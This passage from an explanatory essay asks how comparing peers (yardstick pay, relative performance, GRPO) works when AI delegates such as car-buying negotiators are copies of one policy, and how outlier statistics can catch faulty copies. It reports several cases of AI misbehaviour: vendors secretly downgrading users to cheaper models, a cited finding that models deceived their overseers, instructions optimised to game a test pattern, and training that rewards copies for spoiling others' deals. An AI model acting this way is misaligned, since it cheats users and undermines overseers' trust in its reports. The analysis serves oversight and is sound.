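| | Shleifer's rule | Uniform rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each firm chooses if the two act independently | 4 | 13.1 |
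| Points per round for each firm at that cost | 144 | 353 |
| Points per round for each firm if both choose 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Most a firm can earn in one round by undercutting a partner who chose 20 | 544 | 441 |

The efficient cost was 4, so Shleifer's rule should have worked perfectly if the students had acted independently. But the rule left them little to lose by trying to collude. Under Shleifer's rule, full collusion raised a firm's earnings by 256 points a round over competition, and cheating on a colluding partner brought a one-time gain of 144. Under the uniform rule, collusion added only 47 points and cheating 41. The ratio of the gain from collusion to the gain from cheating, which measures how easily the threat of a return to competition can sustain collusion, is 1.78 under Shleifer's rule and 1.14 under the uniform rule.

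Average costs began at about 13 under both rules. By round 40 they had reached 18.4 under Shleifer's rule, close to the 20 expected under full collusion, while under the uniform rule they never went above 16.8. About 56% of the pairs under Shleifer's rule colluded perfectly in more than half of the rounds, compared with fewer than 20% under the uniform rule. Students tended to move towards their partner's last choice. Under Shleifer's rule, the student with the lower cost in a pair raised it in the next round 58% of the time and lowered it only 9% of the time. Costs fell again in the last few rounds, when students had little future cooperation left to protect.

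The total benefit to consumers and firms reached 76% of its maximum under Shleifer's rule and 88% under the uniform rule. If the students had acted independently, the figures would have been 100% and 91%, so collusion reversed the ranking of the two rules.

Dijkstra and colleagues later ran similar experiments, including some with firms of different sizes, and reached the opposite conclusion. Shleifer's rule led to more collusion than the uniform rule, but its stronger incentive to cut costs outweighed the collusion, and consumers got the lowest prices under it. One possible reason for the different result is that demand in their experiments did not respond to price. In their model, this makes collusion between two firms of equal size equally easy to sustain under either rule, whereas Shleifer's rule made it easier in Potters and colleagues' set-up. The worst design Dijkstra and colleagues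 tested paid every firm the lowest cost in the industry. The lowest-cost firm then gained nothing by cutting its costs further, and no firm gained by breaking a collusive agreement.

Both sets of experiments included industries with only two firms. Potters and colleagues expect the two rules to become more alike as the number of firms grows, because each firm then has less influence on the average. Tacit agreements may also be harder to reach in a larger group.

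A regulator can instead design the payments so that firms gain nothing by colluding. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, studied this for firms that know their own productivity when the regulator does not. A productive firm can make an easy profit by posing as an unproductive one and letting its costs rise. Because the firms' productivities are correlated, comparing them makes posing risky, since a firm that poses looks bad if a similar firm performs well. Two productive firms can avoid this risk by agreeing that both will pose. Tangerås assumed that firms must make the agreement before they learn how productive they are and cannot communicate afterwards. Under these assumptions, collusion harms society only if the firms can also commit to paying each other.

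In an earlier version of the paper, Tangerås (1999) described the regulator's best response as giving productive firms stronger incentives to cut costs, and unproductive firms weaker ones, than it would if collusion were impossible. An unproductive firm then keeps less of what it saves, so a productive firm has less to gain by posing as one. But the weaker incentives also make firms that really are unproductive run less efficiently. Even with this protection, the benefit of yardstick competition disappears as the correlation between firms' productivities becomes nearly perfect.

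## Why paying copies by comparison loses its force

Shleifer's proof changes one company's cost while holding the other companies' costs fixed. This suits waterworks with separate managers but not companies that all run on one AI policy, because one company's cost then cannot change without the others' changing too. Shleifer and Holmström did not consider this case, but their formulas extend to it easily.

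### One policy sets every cost

Put copies of one model in charge of all the water companies in the earlier example. The towns are alike, so every copy settles on the same unit cost, c. The price each company may charge is the average of the others' costs, which is also c, and the transfer equals what the company itself spent. The profit formula becomes

profit = (c − c) × q(c) − R(c) + R(c) = 0

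With 100 units per town, the figures are:

| Unit cost the policy chooses | Customers pay | Government pays | Company spends in total | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $9 | $900 | $25 | $925 | $0 |
| $8 | $800 | $100 | $900 | $0 |
| $7 | $700 | $225 | $925 | $0 |

Customers and the government together save $100 per town if the policy chooses a cost of $8 instead of $10, but the company earns nothing either way. A company that cut its cost alone would keep that $100. When they all cut together, the price falls by as much as the cost, so the customers get the whole saving. The scheme therefore gives the policy no reason to prefer the efficient cost, though it doesn't push the policy towards a bad one either.

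A small preference is then enough to determine what all the copies do. In the earlier example, managers who would pay $30 to avoid a reorganisation still did best by cutting costs, whatever the other company did. A single policy can only choose $8 for both companies or $10 for both, so it will choose $10 if it serves the managers' wishes. The students in Potters and colleagues' experiment took dozens of rounds to get close to that outcome. Copies of one policy can reach it without signalling, so a regulator could not prevent it by stopping them from communicating.

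Most comparison groups would probably be mixed. Let s be the share of a company's peers that run on the same policy, and let the rest be independent. If demand is fixed, the formula gives a profit of (1 − s) times what the company would earn if all its peers were independent. The best cost is still $8, but the company gains less by choosing it. A company that stays at $10 while its independent peers are at $8 loses $100 if s is zero, $50 if s is one half and $10 if s is 90%. Once s passes 70%, the loss is smaller than the $30 the managers gain by avoiding the reorganisation.

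Relative performance pay weakens in the same way. The leasing company's human buyers earned ten cents for each extra dollar they saved, whatever the weight k on the peer average. If copies of one model do the buying, a better policy raises y_i and ȳ together, so the reward for each extra dollar falls to 10 × (1 − k) cents. A larger k removes more of the market's luck from pay, but it also shrinks this reward. With the weights worked out earlier, the reward is 2 cents with one peer, 0.6 cents with four and about 0.025 cents with a hundred.

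Tournaments don't work any better. A human buyer who slacked against a diligent rival won 24% of the time. If one policy does the work of both buyers, each wins half the time, whether or not the policy is diligent.

### Who needs the insurance

Holmström's case for comparison depended on the buyers disliking risk, but a copy of a model has no income to protect. A user who wanted to reward good results could base the reward on the raw savings without having to compensate the copy for a bad month.

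The vendor does have an income, and the market may be its main risk. Suppose a vendor serves 10,000 users and collects ten cents of every dollar saved. If individual luck moves each user's savings by $50, as in the earlier example, it mostly cancels out across users and moves total fees by only about $500. A market shock of $100 hits every user at once and moves total fees by $100,000. A cautious vendor might therefore like a contract that pays by the gap. But that contract would also remove any reward for a better policy, and adjusting the fees for a published index of car prices could give the vendor the same protection.

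### What a vendor can change unseen

A copy does not choose which model it runs on or how much computation it may use. The vendor chooses both, and the user normally sees neither. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, modelled this as a moral hazard problem. Their agent secretly picks a language model and a number of tokens to spend on a task. The principal sees only the quality of the output and pays the agent a share of its value, α. Quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off:

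quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k (unrelated to the weight on the peer average) is how quickly it gets there. The agent pays for the tokens, so it adds more until the next one costs as much as it brings in. If a token costs c, this happens at

x = (1/k) × ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk)

At a share of τ or less, the agent spends nothing. A flat fee is a share of zero, so in this model an agent on a flat fee would do no work. A real vendor that did no work would soon lose its customers, but one that just did less work might keep them.

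The share also determines which model the agent uses. Usually the cheaper model becomes worth running at a lower share than the stronger one, so the agent uses the cheaper model below some threshold share and switches to the stronger one above it. If that threshold is over 100%, no share is large enough to make the agent switch. If the stronger model becomes worth running at a lower share than the cheaper one, the agent never uses the cheaper one.

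Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of six small open models rose with the number of tokens, on a set of mathematics problems and a set of exam questions from many subjects. They used the fitted curves, with an allowance for the tokens a model spends before it can answer anything, to predict the thresholds. A learning algorithm then played the agent for 2,000 rounds, choosing a model and a token budget each time. These are some of the results for mathematics:

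| Cheaper and stronger model | Predicted threshold | Threshold the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 25.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek R1 1.5B | over 100% | always used the cheaper model |

A small change in pay can make a large difference to quality. For the two Llama models, accuracy on the fitted curves is about 47% just below the threshold and 70% just above it. A second algorithm, which played the principal and tried 21 shares, also settled close to the theoretically optimal share. But the researchers chose most of the token prices so that a threshold would exist. The experiments therefore show that a profit-seeking agent will find the threshold, but not how many real vendors are below it.

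This contract works without comparing agents, but it needs a way to measure quality. An answer to a mathematics problem can be checked against the known answer, but a car purchase has no known best price to check against. Sreenivas and Larson leave tasks with no known best answer to future work, and comparing copies looks most useful for those same tasks.

Comparison can expose a vendor that cheats a few of its users. Imagine that a vendor moves some users to a cheaper model, which saves each of them $300 less. In a large group, and leaving luck aside, the gaps are:

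| Users on the cheaper model | Gap for those users | Gap for the other users | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$297 | +$3 | $3 |
| 50% | −$150 | +$150 | $150 |
| 90% | −$30 | +$270 | $270 |
| 100% | $0 | none left | $300 |

If a vendor downgrades 1% of users, there is a large gap between each victim's copy and other users' copies, though it takes some statistics to tell that gap from chance. As the vendor downgrades more people, the total harm grows but each victim's gap shrinks, until at 100% there is no gap. A vendor that worried only about this comparison would therefore do better to downgrade everyone than to downgrade only some users.

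Basing the fees on the gap would not give the vendor a reason to run a better model. The gaps in any group add up to zero, because each user's result is added once in that user's own gap and subtracted once, in total, across the others' gaps. If 10,000 users each pay $40 plus ten cents for every dollar of their gap, the vendor collects $400,000 whichever model it runs. The total is the same even if the copies differ, so the vendor has no reason to improve the service for only some users either, and it can raise its profit only by spending less.

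Pay that rises with the peers' results works better here. In Kambhampati's example, paying each agent $50 only if both succeeded did not make the effortless but unreliable shortcut less tempting, because each agent took the other's choice as given. A vendor that chooses for both agents would prefer the reliable method, which earns it $25 per agent after costs, compared with about $12.50 for the shortcut. If the principal paid an agent only when it succeeded and the other failed, the reliable method would lose the vendor $25 per agent, while the shortcut would still earn about $12.50. These figures, like Kambhampati's, assume that luck affects the two agents independently. In a volatile market, paying for joint success would expose the vendor to more risk.

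### Comparing rival vendors

Comparison works again when each agent is compared with other vendors' agents. If the leasing company hires three vendors, it can pay each one by how its average saving compares with the average of the other two. The market affects all three, so the comparison cancels its effect. Each vendor's pay still depends on the quality of its policy, because a vendor can't change its rivals' policies.

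With a base fee of $50 per purchase and ten cents for each dollar of the gap, the fees might be:

| Vendor | Average saving | Average of the other two | Fee per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $700 | $80 |
| B | $900 | $750 | $65 |
| C | $500 | $950 | $5 |

If vendor C adopts a better model that saves $900, its fee rises from $5 to $45, so the upgrade is worth making if it costs less than $40 per purchase. If C doesn't upgrade and can't cover its costs with a $5 fee, the leasing company must be willing to lose it as a vendor, just as Shleifer's regulator must be willing to let a waterworks fail.

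The company also has to make sure that no vendor gets the easier purchases. Shleifer would adjust for such differences with a regression, but a company with many cars to buy can assign the purchases to vendors at random. If each vendor makes 1,000 purchases, individual luck of $50 per purchase would move its average by less than $2. An ordinary car buyer has only one purchase to assign, so a consumer organisation or a marketplace would have to run the comparison instead.

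Rival brands may still share a policy. CarEdge builds its negotiator on existing language models, and a competitor could use the same ones. Suppose vendors A and B use the same underlying model and C does not. If an improvement to that model saves $100 per purchase, A's fee rises by $5 instead of $10, because B makes up half of A's yardstick and improves too. If all three use the model, the improvement raises none of their fees. Vendors, like utilities, might also collude.

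### How training learns from comparison

Developers already compare a single policy's outputs when they train it, and the comparison works there. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make answers that earned high rewards more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version of this called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard method at the time needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times (64 in DeepSeekMath) and uses the average reward of those answers as the estimate. GRPO is still in use. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used it to train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks before combining them into one model.

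Each answer gets a score called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm then makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

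The advantages add up to zero, like the gaps between one vendor's users, yet the policy improves, because the algorithm does not work by increasing their total. It treats the four rewards as fixed and uses them to determine which answers to make more likely. A better policy will raise the average in the next round, but the current update does not include that effect. The calculation therefore resembles Shleifer's proof, in which one result changes while the peers' results stay the same.

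A short proof shows that subtracting an average does not bias the update. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and let ∇ stand for the change in a quantity as the weights change. Subtracting a number b that does not depend on the answer alters the expected update by −b times

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Including the answer's own reward in the group average only makes the step slightly shorter. The subtraction reduces noise. A hard question lowers the rewards of all its answers, much as a price rise lowers every buyer's savings, and subtracting the group average removes this common shock.

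The proof assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied cases where this assumption fails, such as when developers reward answers for differing from one another. They proved that GRPO then favours answers that lower the rewards of the rest of the group, which makes training a zero-sum tournament between samples of one policy. In one experiment, they trained a model to reproduce the spread of opinion in surveys from many countries. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model give the majority's answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credited each answer with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08. This could matter for delegates that compete for the same cars during training, because GRPO would reward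 a copy for spoiling the others' deals.

Even with independent rewards, GRPO cannot correct a fault present in every answer. For example, four attempts at a purchase might save $600, $200, $400 and $800. The average is $500, and the gaps from it are +$100, −$300, −$100 and +$300. If a fault cost each attempt $800, the savings without it would have been $1,400, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,600. The average would have been $1,300, but the gaps would have been the same. The update is therefore the same with or without the fault, and does nothing to correct it.

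The algorithm can correct a fault that some answers lack. If 1% of answers lack it, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. When rewards are 1 or 0, a single faultless answer among 16 gets an advantage of almost 4, so training can reinforce good behaviour even when it is rare. Training on other questions may also happen to remove the fault, since all questions change the same weights. But if every answer to every question has the fault, comparing answers can't correct it.

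*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are 1 or 0, the size of the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the answers are right, and zero when they are all right or all wrong. Some versions of GRPO also penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only this penalty remains when the answers are all right or all wrong.

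*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and draws new questions until the batch is full. Its developers were mainly concerned about questions the model always got right, which became more common during training. The filter raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. But it also removes questions the model always gets wrong, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for this because the hardest questions are the most likely to be removed. The same problem arises in safety training, where *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out prompts on which the model fails every time, on the grounds that they contribute nothing to the update.

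Checking each answer against a correct answer or a rule shows that those answers failed, but subtracting the average discards that information. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested scoring each answer against a fixed reference instead. When every answer fails, each then gets a negative score, and the algorithm makes all of them less likely. In one run with four answers per question, 69% of the groups had been unanimous. With groups of that size, the fixed reference raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 28.4% to 73.8%. With eight answers per question, the gain was much smaller, from 81.7% to 85.8%, presumably because larger groups are less often unanimous.

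### Whether the agents respond to rewards

The copies themselves might still respond to a comparison, as human buyers would. Economists have begun to model AI agents on this assumption. In Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (2025), a designer chooses how many identical, autonomous agents to put on a team and how to reward them, and the agents adjust their behaviour to rewards and penalties. Ray proved that when conditions change, such as when results become more uncertain, the designer should change the team's size and keep the rewards the same. Ray acknowledges that real agents may be more diverse and that monetary incentives may not work in every setting.

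Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives will work well on AI agents. Incentives rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might be able to build it in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem incentives are supposed to solve. Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A bonus won't help a delegate that doesn't know how to get a better price. Kolt doesn't expect monitoring to be enough either, since agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and AI monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch.

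By contrast, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' assumption of rational self-interest may suit language models better than people, because developers train the models to optimise an objective. They also cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers to pursue other goals. They propose research on adapting Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, among other tools, to AI agents, but do not test the idea.

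The best evidence on whether models respond to incentives comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026). In the main experiment, a model could answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give up those points and lose some more to discover a danger facing another agent. Discovering the danger made the team succeed, which earned one point, and the model received a share of that point. A model maximizing only its own score should therefore choose to discover the danger when its share exceeded 0.35 plus the deduction. Malenfant varied the share and the deduction over 3,015 decisions per model.

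Three models switched very close to the predicted point. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when doing so meant a net loss of 0.05 points, and always paid when it meant a net gain of 0.05. On average, its switching point was within 0.013 of the prediction, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every setting. Fable paid in 97.9% of the cases where it lost points by doing so, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasons, it sometimes put the other agent's safety first. But in a fuller version of the game, where the other agent was also a live model, Fable stopped paying altogether as the fee rose.

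So at least some models respond precisely to incentives, which counts against the strongest reading of Kolt's argument. But the rewards were points in a prompt, and a model that maximises its score may just be following instructions, without having preferences of its own. Models also differed in how they responded, so a user could not assume that a particular delegate would respond to incentives.

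Malenfant's game gave agents a share of the team's success and did not rank them. If a user promised every copy a bonus for beating the average, a copy that treated the others' results as fixed might well haggle harder, which would benefit all the users. A copy that took into account that the others had the same policy and instructions would conclude that extra effort could not improve its expected rank. How current models would reason is an open question. A user could also ask the delegate to haggle harder without setting up a contest, but that kind of instruction had no clear effect on prices in Project Deal.

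Rewarding results can also produce a shortcut instead of more effort. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark's instructions to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the rate fell to zero.

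## How one bad result is told from chance

Paying a vendor by the gap between a copy's result and the peer average gives the vendor no reason to run a better model, but the gap can still help show that one copy has gone wrong. It reflects any fault that only some copies have, such as an outdated price guide, as well as the user's circumstances and luck. Someone has to decide whether the gap is too large for luck to explain.

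Suppose 10,000 people use copies of one delegate to buy similar cars, and luck and circumstances give their results a standard deviation of $600. The $600 is invented, but real prices vary at least as much. For its *2026 Toyota RAV4 Hybrid XSE Price Study*, CarEdge asked 100 dealers to price the same car for the same buyer profile. The 32 quotes it could verify differed by up to $9,221. If such quotes follow a bell curve, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about $2,200. Final prices should vary less, because a delegate can take the best of several quotes.

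Now suppose that car prices rise by $1,000 for everyone, and one user pays $3,400 more than the norm before the rise. The check has six steps:

1. Choose the comparison group. The peers should have bought similar cars after the price rise. If half of them bought before it, the user's result would look $500 worse than it was. The group can also be too narrow. If it contained only users with the same stale price guide, the fault would lower the average too and cancel out.
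2. Leave the tested user out of the average. This hardly matters among 10,000 users, but in a group of five, including the user would shrink the gap by a fifth.
3. Subtract. Against the old norm, the user "saved" −$3,400 and the peers −$1,000, so the gap is −$2,400. (With only a few peers, it is better to subtract a little less than the whole average.)
4. Divide by the usual spread. A gap of −$2,400 is four standard deviations of $600.
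5. Compare the answer with a threshold set in advance. A common choice is three standard deviations, here $1,800, and this user is well past it.
6. Find out why. The gap looks the same whether the copy had a stale price guide, a dealer tricked it, the buyer insisted on a rare colour or the user was unlucky. Someone has to read the copy's messages and tool records to tell.

### False alarms among thousands of users

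If results follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the average by chance. Among 10,000 users that is about 27 people, even if every copy works perfectly, and about half of them got unusually good deals. Chance would produce only 0.3 results among those 10,000 users that are at least four standard deviations worse than average, so the user who overpaid by $2,400 probably wasn't just unlucky.

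A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies have a fault that costs $1,500, and the vendor flags only bad results:

| Threshold | Loss needed for a flag | Faulty copies flagged | Sound copies flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | $1,200 | 69 | 225 | 77% |
| 3 standard deviations | $1,800 | 31 | 13 | 30% |
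| 4 standard deviations | $2,400 | 7 | 0.3 | 4% |

The expected value of the last column is the false discovery rate, which a vendor can control by choosing the threshold. For each possible threshold, the vendor divides the number of users chance alone would put beyond it by the number actually beyond it. The vendor then picks the lowest threshold at which this ratio is no more than, say, 10%. In the example, that threshold is about 3.6 standard deviations and would flag around 14 users, one or two of them falsely. If no copy had a fault, the method would usually flag nobody.

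In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe how England's health regulator dealt with this problem on a larger scale. It watched for unexpected deaths across about 1,200 patient groups in 160 hospital trusts, or nearly 200,000 series of figures. They found that keeping the false discovery rate below 10% generally led to a threshold near a one-in-1,000 probability. They then fixed it there, because a threshold that moves with the data is hard to justify to the public. By contrast, the American rating system HealthGrades gave one star or five to any hospital outside the middle 90% of what chance would produce. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each category, and HealthGrades reported 10% to 15% in each, so between a third and a half of those ratings were probably false positives.

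All these probabilities assume a bell curve, which car prices may not follow. A dealer will rarely sell far below cost, but a buyer can overpay by thousands. A distribution has "heavy tails" if extreme results are more common than under a bell curve. With one standard example (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and the same $600 standard deviation, about 138 of the 10,000 users would be more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction by chance, and 62 more than four. About 31 people with sound copies would then get a result as bad as the user's.

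A vendor with plenty of old results can count how often past gaps were at least as bad as the user's, without assuming any curve. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also mention this approach. Estimating a one-in-1,000 event this way takes many thousands of purchases, some of which may have involved faulty copies.

### When many copies are faulty

Large errors distort both the average and the spread, which can hide the errors, an effect statisticians call masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates it with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, which is the maximum for a group of five. Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from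 the mean, so a three-standard-deviation rule can't flag anything in a group of ten or fewer if the tested value is included in calculating the mean and the spread.

The median, or middle value, is much harder to distort than the mean. In the example it is 6.28 with or without the error. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it agrees with the standard deviation under a bell curve. Here the MAD is 0.044 with or without the error, and the wrong value is 1,277.5 MADs from the median. Under a bell curve the median is a less precise estimate than the mean, but the difference matters little in a large group. Among 10,000 users, the median's standard error would be about $7.50, compared with $6 for the mean.

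Leaving the tested user out of the average prevents that user's own fault from distorting it, but not the faults of others. Suppose a bad software update reaches some of the copies and costs each of their users $3,000. A typical victim would score as follows:

| Share of copies with the fault | Score using mean and standard deviation | Score using median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
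| 10% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.4 |

A three-standard-deviation rule measured from the mean misses the typical victim once a tenth of the copies are faulty. The median and MAD work until somewhere between 20% and 30% are faulty, when the victims' results make even the MAD too large. The vendor can do better by taking the spread from an ordinary month before the update. With that usual spread of $600, a typical victim in the last row scores 4.4. A chart of all the results would also show a second hump about $3,000 below the first.

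Once more than half of the copies are faulty, the median copy is faulty too, and the sound copies just look lucky. If every copy has the fault, it creates no gap between any copy and the median.

### Small losses over many deals

A fault that costs $300 per deal is only half a standard deviation, and a single purchase has less than a 1% chance of revealing it. Luck averages out over repeated deals, however. After n deals, the standard deviation of a user's average gap falls to $600/√n. To have an 80% chance of passing a threshold of three standard deviations, the true loss must be 3.84 standard deviations: 3 to reach the threshold and 0.84 to allow for good luck. The number of deals needed is therefore

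n = (3.84 × $600 / loss per deal)²

A loss of $600 per deal takes about 15 deals to detect, a loss of $300 about 59, and a loss of $100 about 530. A person buying for personal use won't buy 59 cars, but a leasing company might. A vendor could also pool deals from users who share a suspected cause of the loss, such as 59 people whose copies all relied on one price guide. That would test the price guide rather than any one user's copy.

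Hospital regulators use funnel plots to show how chance variation shrinks as the number of cases grows. Each hospital is a dot, further right if it has more cases and higher if its results are worse. A horizontal line marks the benchmark, and curved limits on either side, usually at about two and three standard deviations, get closer to the line as the number of cases grows. For the car buyers, the outer limit would be $1,800 from the line after one purchase, $600 after nine and $180 after a hundred. According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, Spiegelhalter proposed these plots as an alternative to league tables, and they have become the standard approach. A league table of car buyers would mostly have one-time buyers at the top and bottom, because luck affects their averages the most.

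A dot inside the funnel is weak evidence that performance is acceptable. England's health service began publishing individual surgeons' death rates in 2013, and Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Individual surgeon mortality rates* how often those figures would identify a dangerous surgeon. For colon cancer operations, the national death rate was 3% and the median surgeon had 55 cases. A surgeon with that caseload and a true death rate of 9% had only about a 20% chance of being above the upper limit, set at roughly two standard deviations. Raising the chance to 90% would take more than 200 cases. Deaths after thyroid surgery are so rare that a surgeon with five times the usual rate would probably go undetected for a whole career. Across six types of operation, only one surgeon had been marked as unacceptable in the published figures.

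Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that happen more often. For a delegate, those might include the number of dealers it contacted or how often it accepted a first offer. Such counts may vary less than prices, so it could take fewer deals to detect a fault. However, a copy can contact many dealers and still bargain badly.

More data does not solve everything, because some differences between users are lasting. One buyer may live near a single dealer, and that buyer's results won't average out to the norm however many cars they buy. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call the resulting extra variation between hospitals overdispersion, and widen the limits to allow for it. If lasting differences have a standard deviation of $200, the scaled gap becomes

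gap / √($600²/n + $200²)

As n grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero, but the second doesn't change. So a steady loss of $300 scores 1.5 on average even after a thousand deals, and the 59-deal estimate holds only if the comparison already accounts for lasting differences.

Wider limits also leave some real problems undetected. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Only four of 877 yearly results were above the widest upper limit. But even among results inside the narrowest limits, units differed by more than chance would explain. For two patients with the same risk at two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13% higher at the worse one. Some units were on the high-mortality side of the funnel year after year without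 crossing the outer limit.

A running total can catch such patterns sooner than a yearly plot. The English system used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let z be the latest result in standard deviations, with bad results positive:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 2 × (z − 1))

A result more than one standard deviation worse than average raises the total, and anything better lowers it. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a new problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use 3 as the level for an alert and 5 for an alarm. A user whose every deal was 1.5 standard deviations worse than average would trigger the alert on the third deal and the alarm on the fifth, even though no single deal would stand out. The 2 in the formula suits shifts of about two standard deviations. To catch a steady loss of $300, the vendor would have to adjust the formula for smaller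 shifts.

### What a flag leads to

Very bad results are usually partly due to bad luck, so they tend to be followed by better ones even if nothing changes, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose again that luck has a standard deviation of $600 and lasting differences have a standard deviation of $200. Lasting differences then make up a tenth of the variance, so if no copy has a fault, a user with a gap of −$2,400 should expect a gap of only about −$240 next time. A vendor that tried to repair every flagged copy would therefore see a large improvement even if the repairs did nothing. The vendor would learn more by having the same copy collect a second set of quotes before changing anything, since a real fault would probably persist.

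Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. The government set each English hospital trust a target for reducing infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, based on its count in 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but happened to have only 23 in 2003–04. It had 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years and missed its target each time, partly because its baseline was low by chance.

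The choice of statistical method also affects who gets flagged. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared three standard methods on 41 hospitals that perform heart surgery. Together, the methods flagged three hospitals as outliers, but only one was flagged by every method.

Regulators therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate. The English system raised 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. After checking for recording errors and unusual patients, the regulator took up 42 of them with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led to an improvement plan. Innocent explanations are common. A pilot study prompted by Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered over 200 patients, found that many doctors had high death rates because they looked after people in care homes. Such explanations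 can be wrong, though. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its alerts on how it coded its records, until an investigation found sustained excess deaths and serious failures of organisation.

The regulator also tested its method by inspecting some trusts at random, along with those it had selected using a broader set of data. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had wrongly declared that they met a standard in 26% of the targeted checks and 13% of the random ones. Targeting doubled the chance of finding a problem, but there were still many problems at trusts that had not been selected. A vendor could test its method the same way by reading the records of some randomly chosen copies along with those of the flagged ones.

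### Who has the results

Each car buyer sees only one price, but the vendor sees all 10,000, and the operator of a marketplace where delegates trade may see them too. Anthropic could measure how much worse Haiku's users did in Project Deal because it had records of every sale.

A vendor has reasons to keep such a comparison private. Customers who learned they had overpaid might demand refunds, and dealers would learn from published prices how low the delegate usually gets them to go. The figures vendors do publish may be of little help. By late October 2026, CarEdge (2026) was reporting 157,314 negotiations and $74.1 million in savings, but without the average and spread for similar cars, a customer can't tell from those totals whether their own deal was unusually bad.

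CarEdge does pool its delegates' results, but it uses them to grade dealers. According to Auto Dealer Today's *Free Public Scoring System Rewards Honest Dealer Prices* (2026), CarEdge's Dealer Transparency Index rates more than 4,600 US dealerships, using over 40,000 quotes that its AI negotiator collected. CarEdge's *Press Kit* reports that 37% of the quotes in its pricing experiments included extras the buyer had not requested. Copies are well suited to grading dealers because if the same delegate asks every dealer for the same car, differences in the quotes come mostly from the dealers. The grades could also improve a comparison of copies by showing which users had to deal with expensive dealers.

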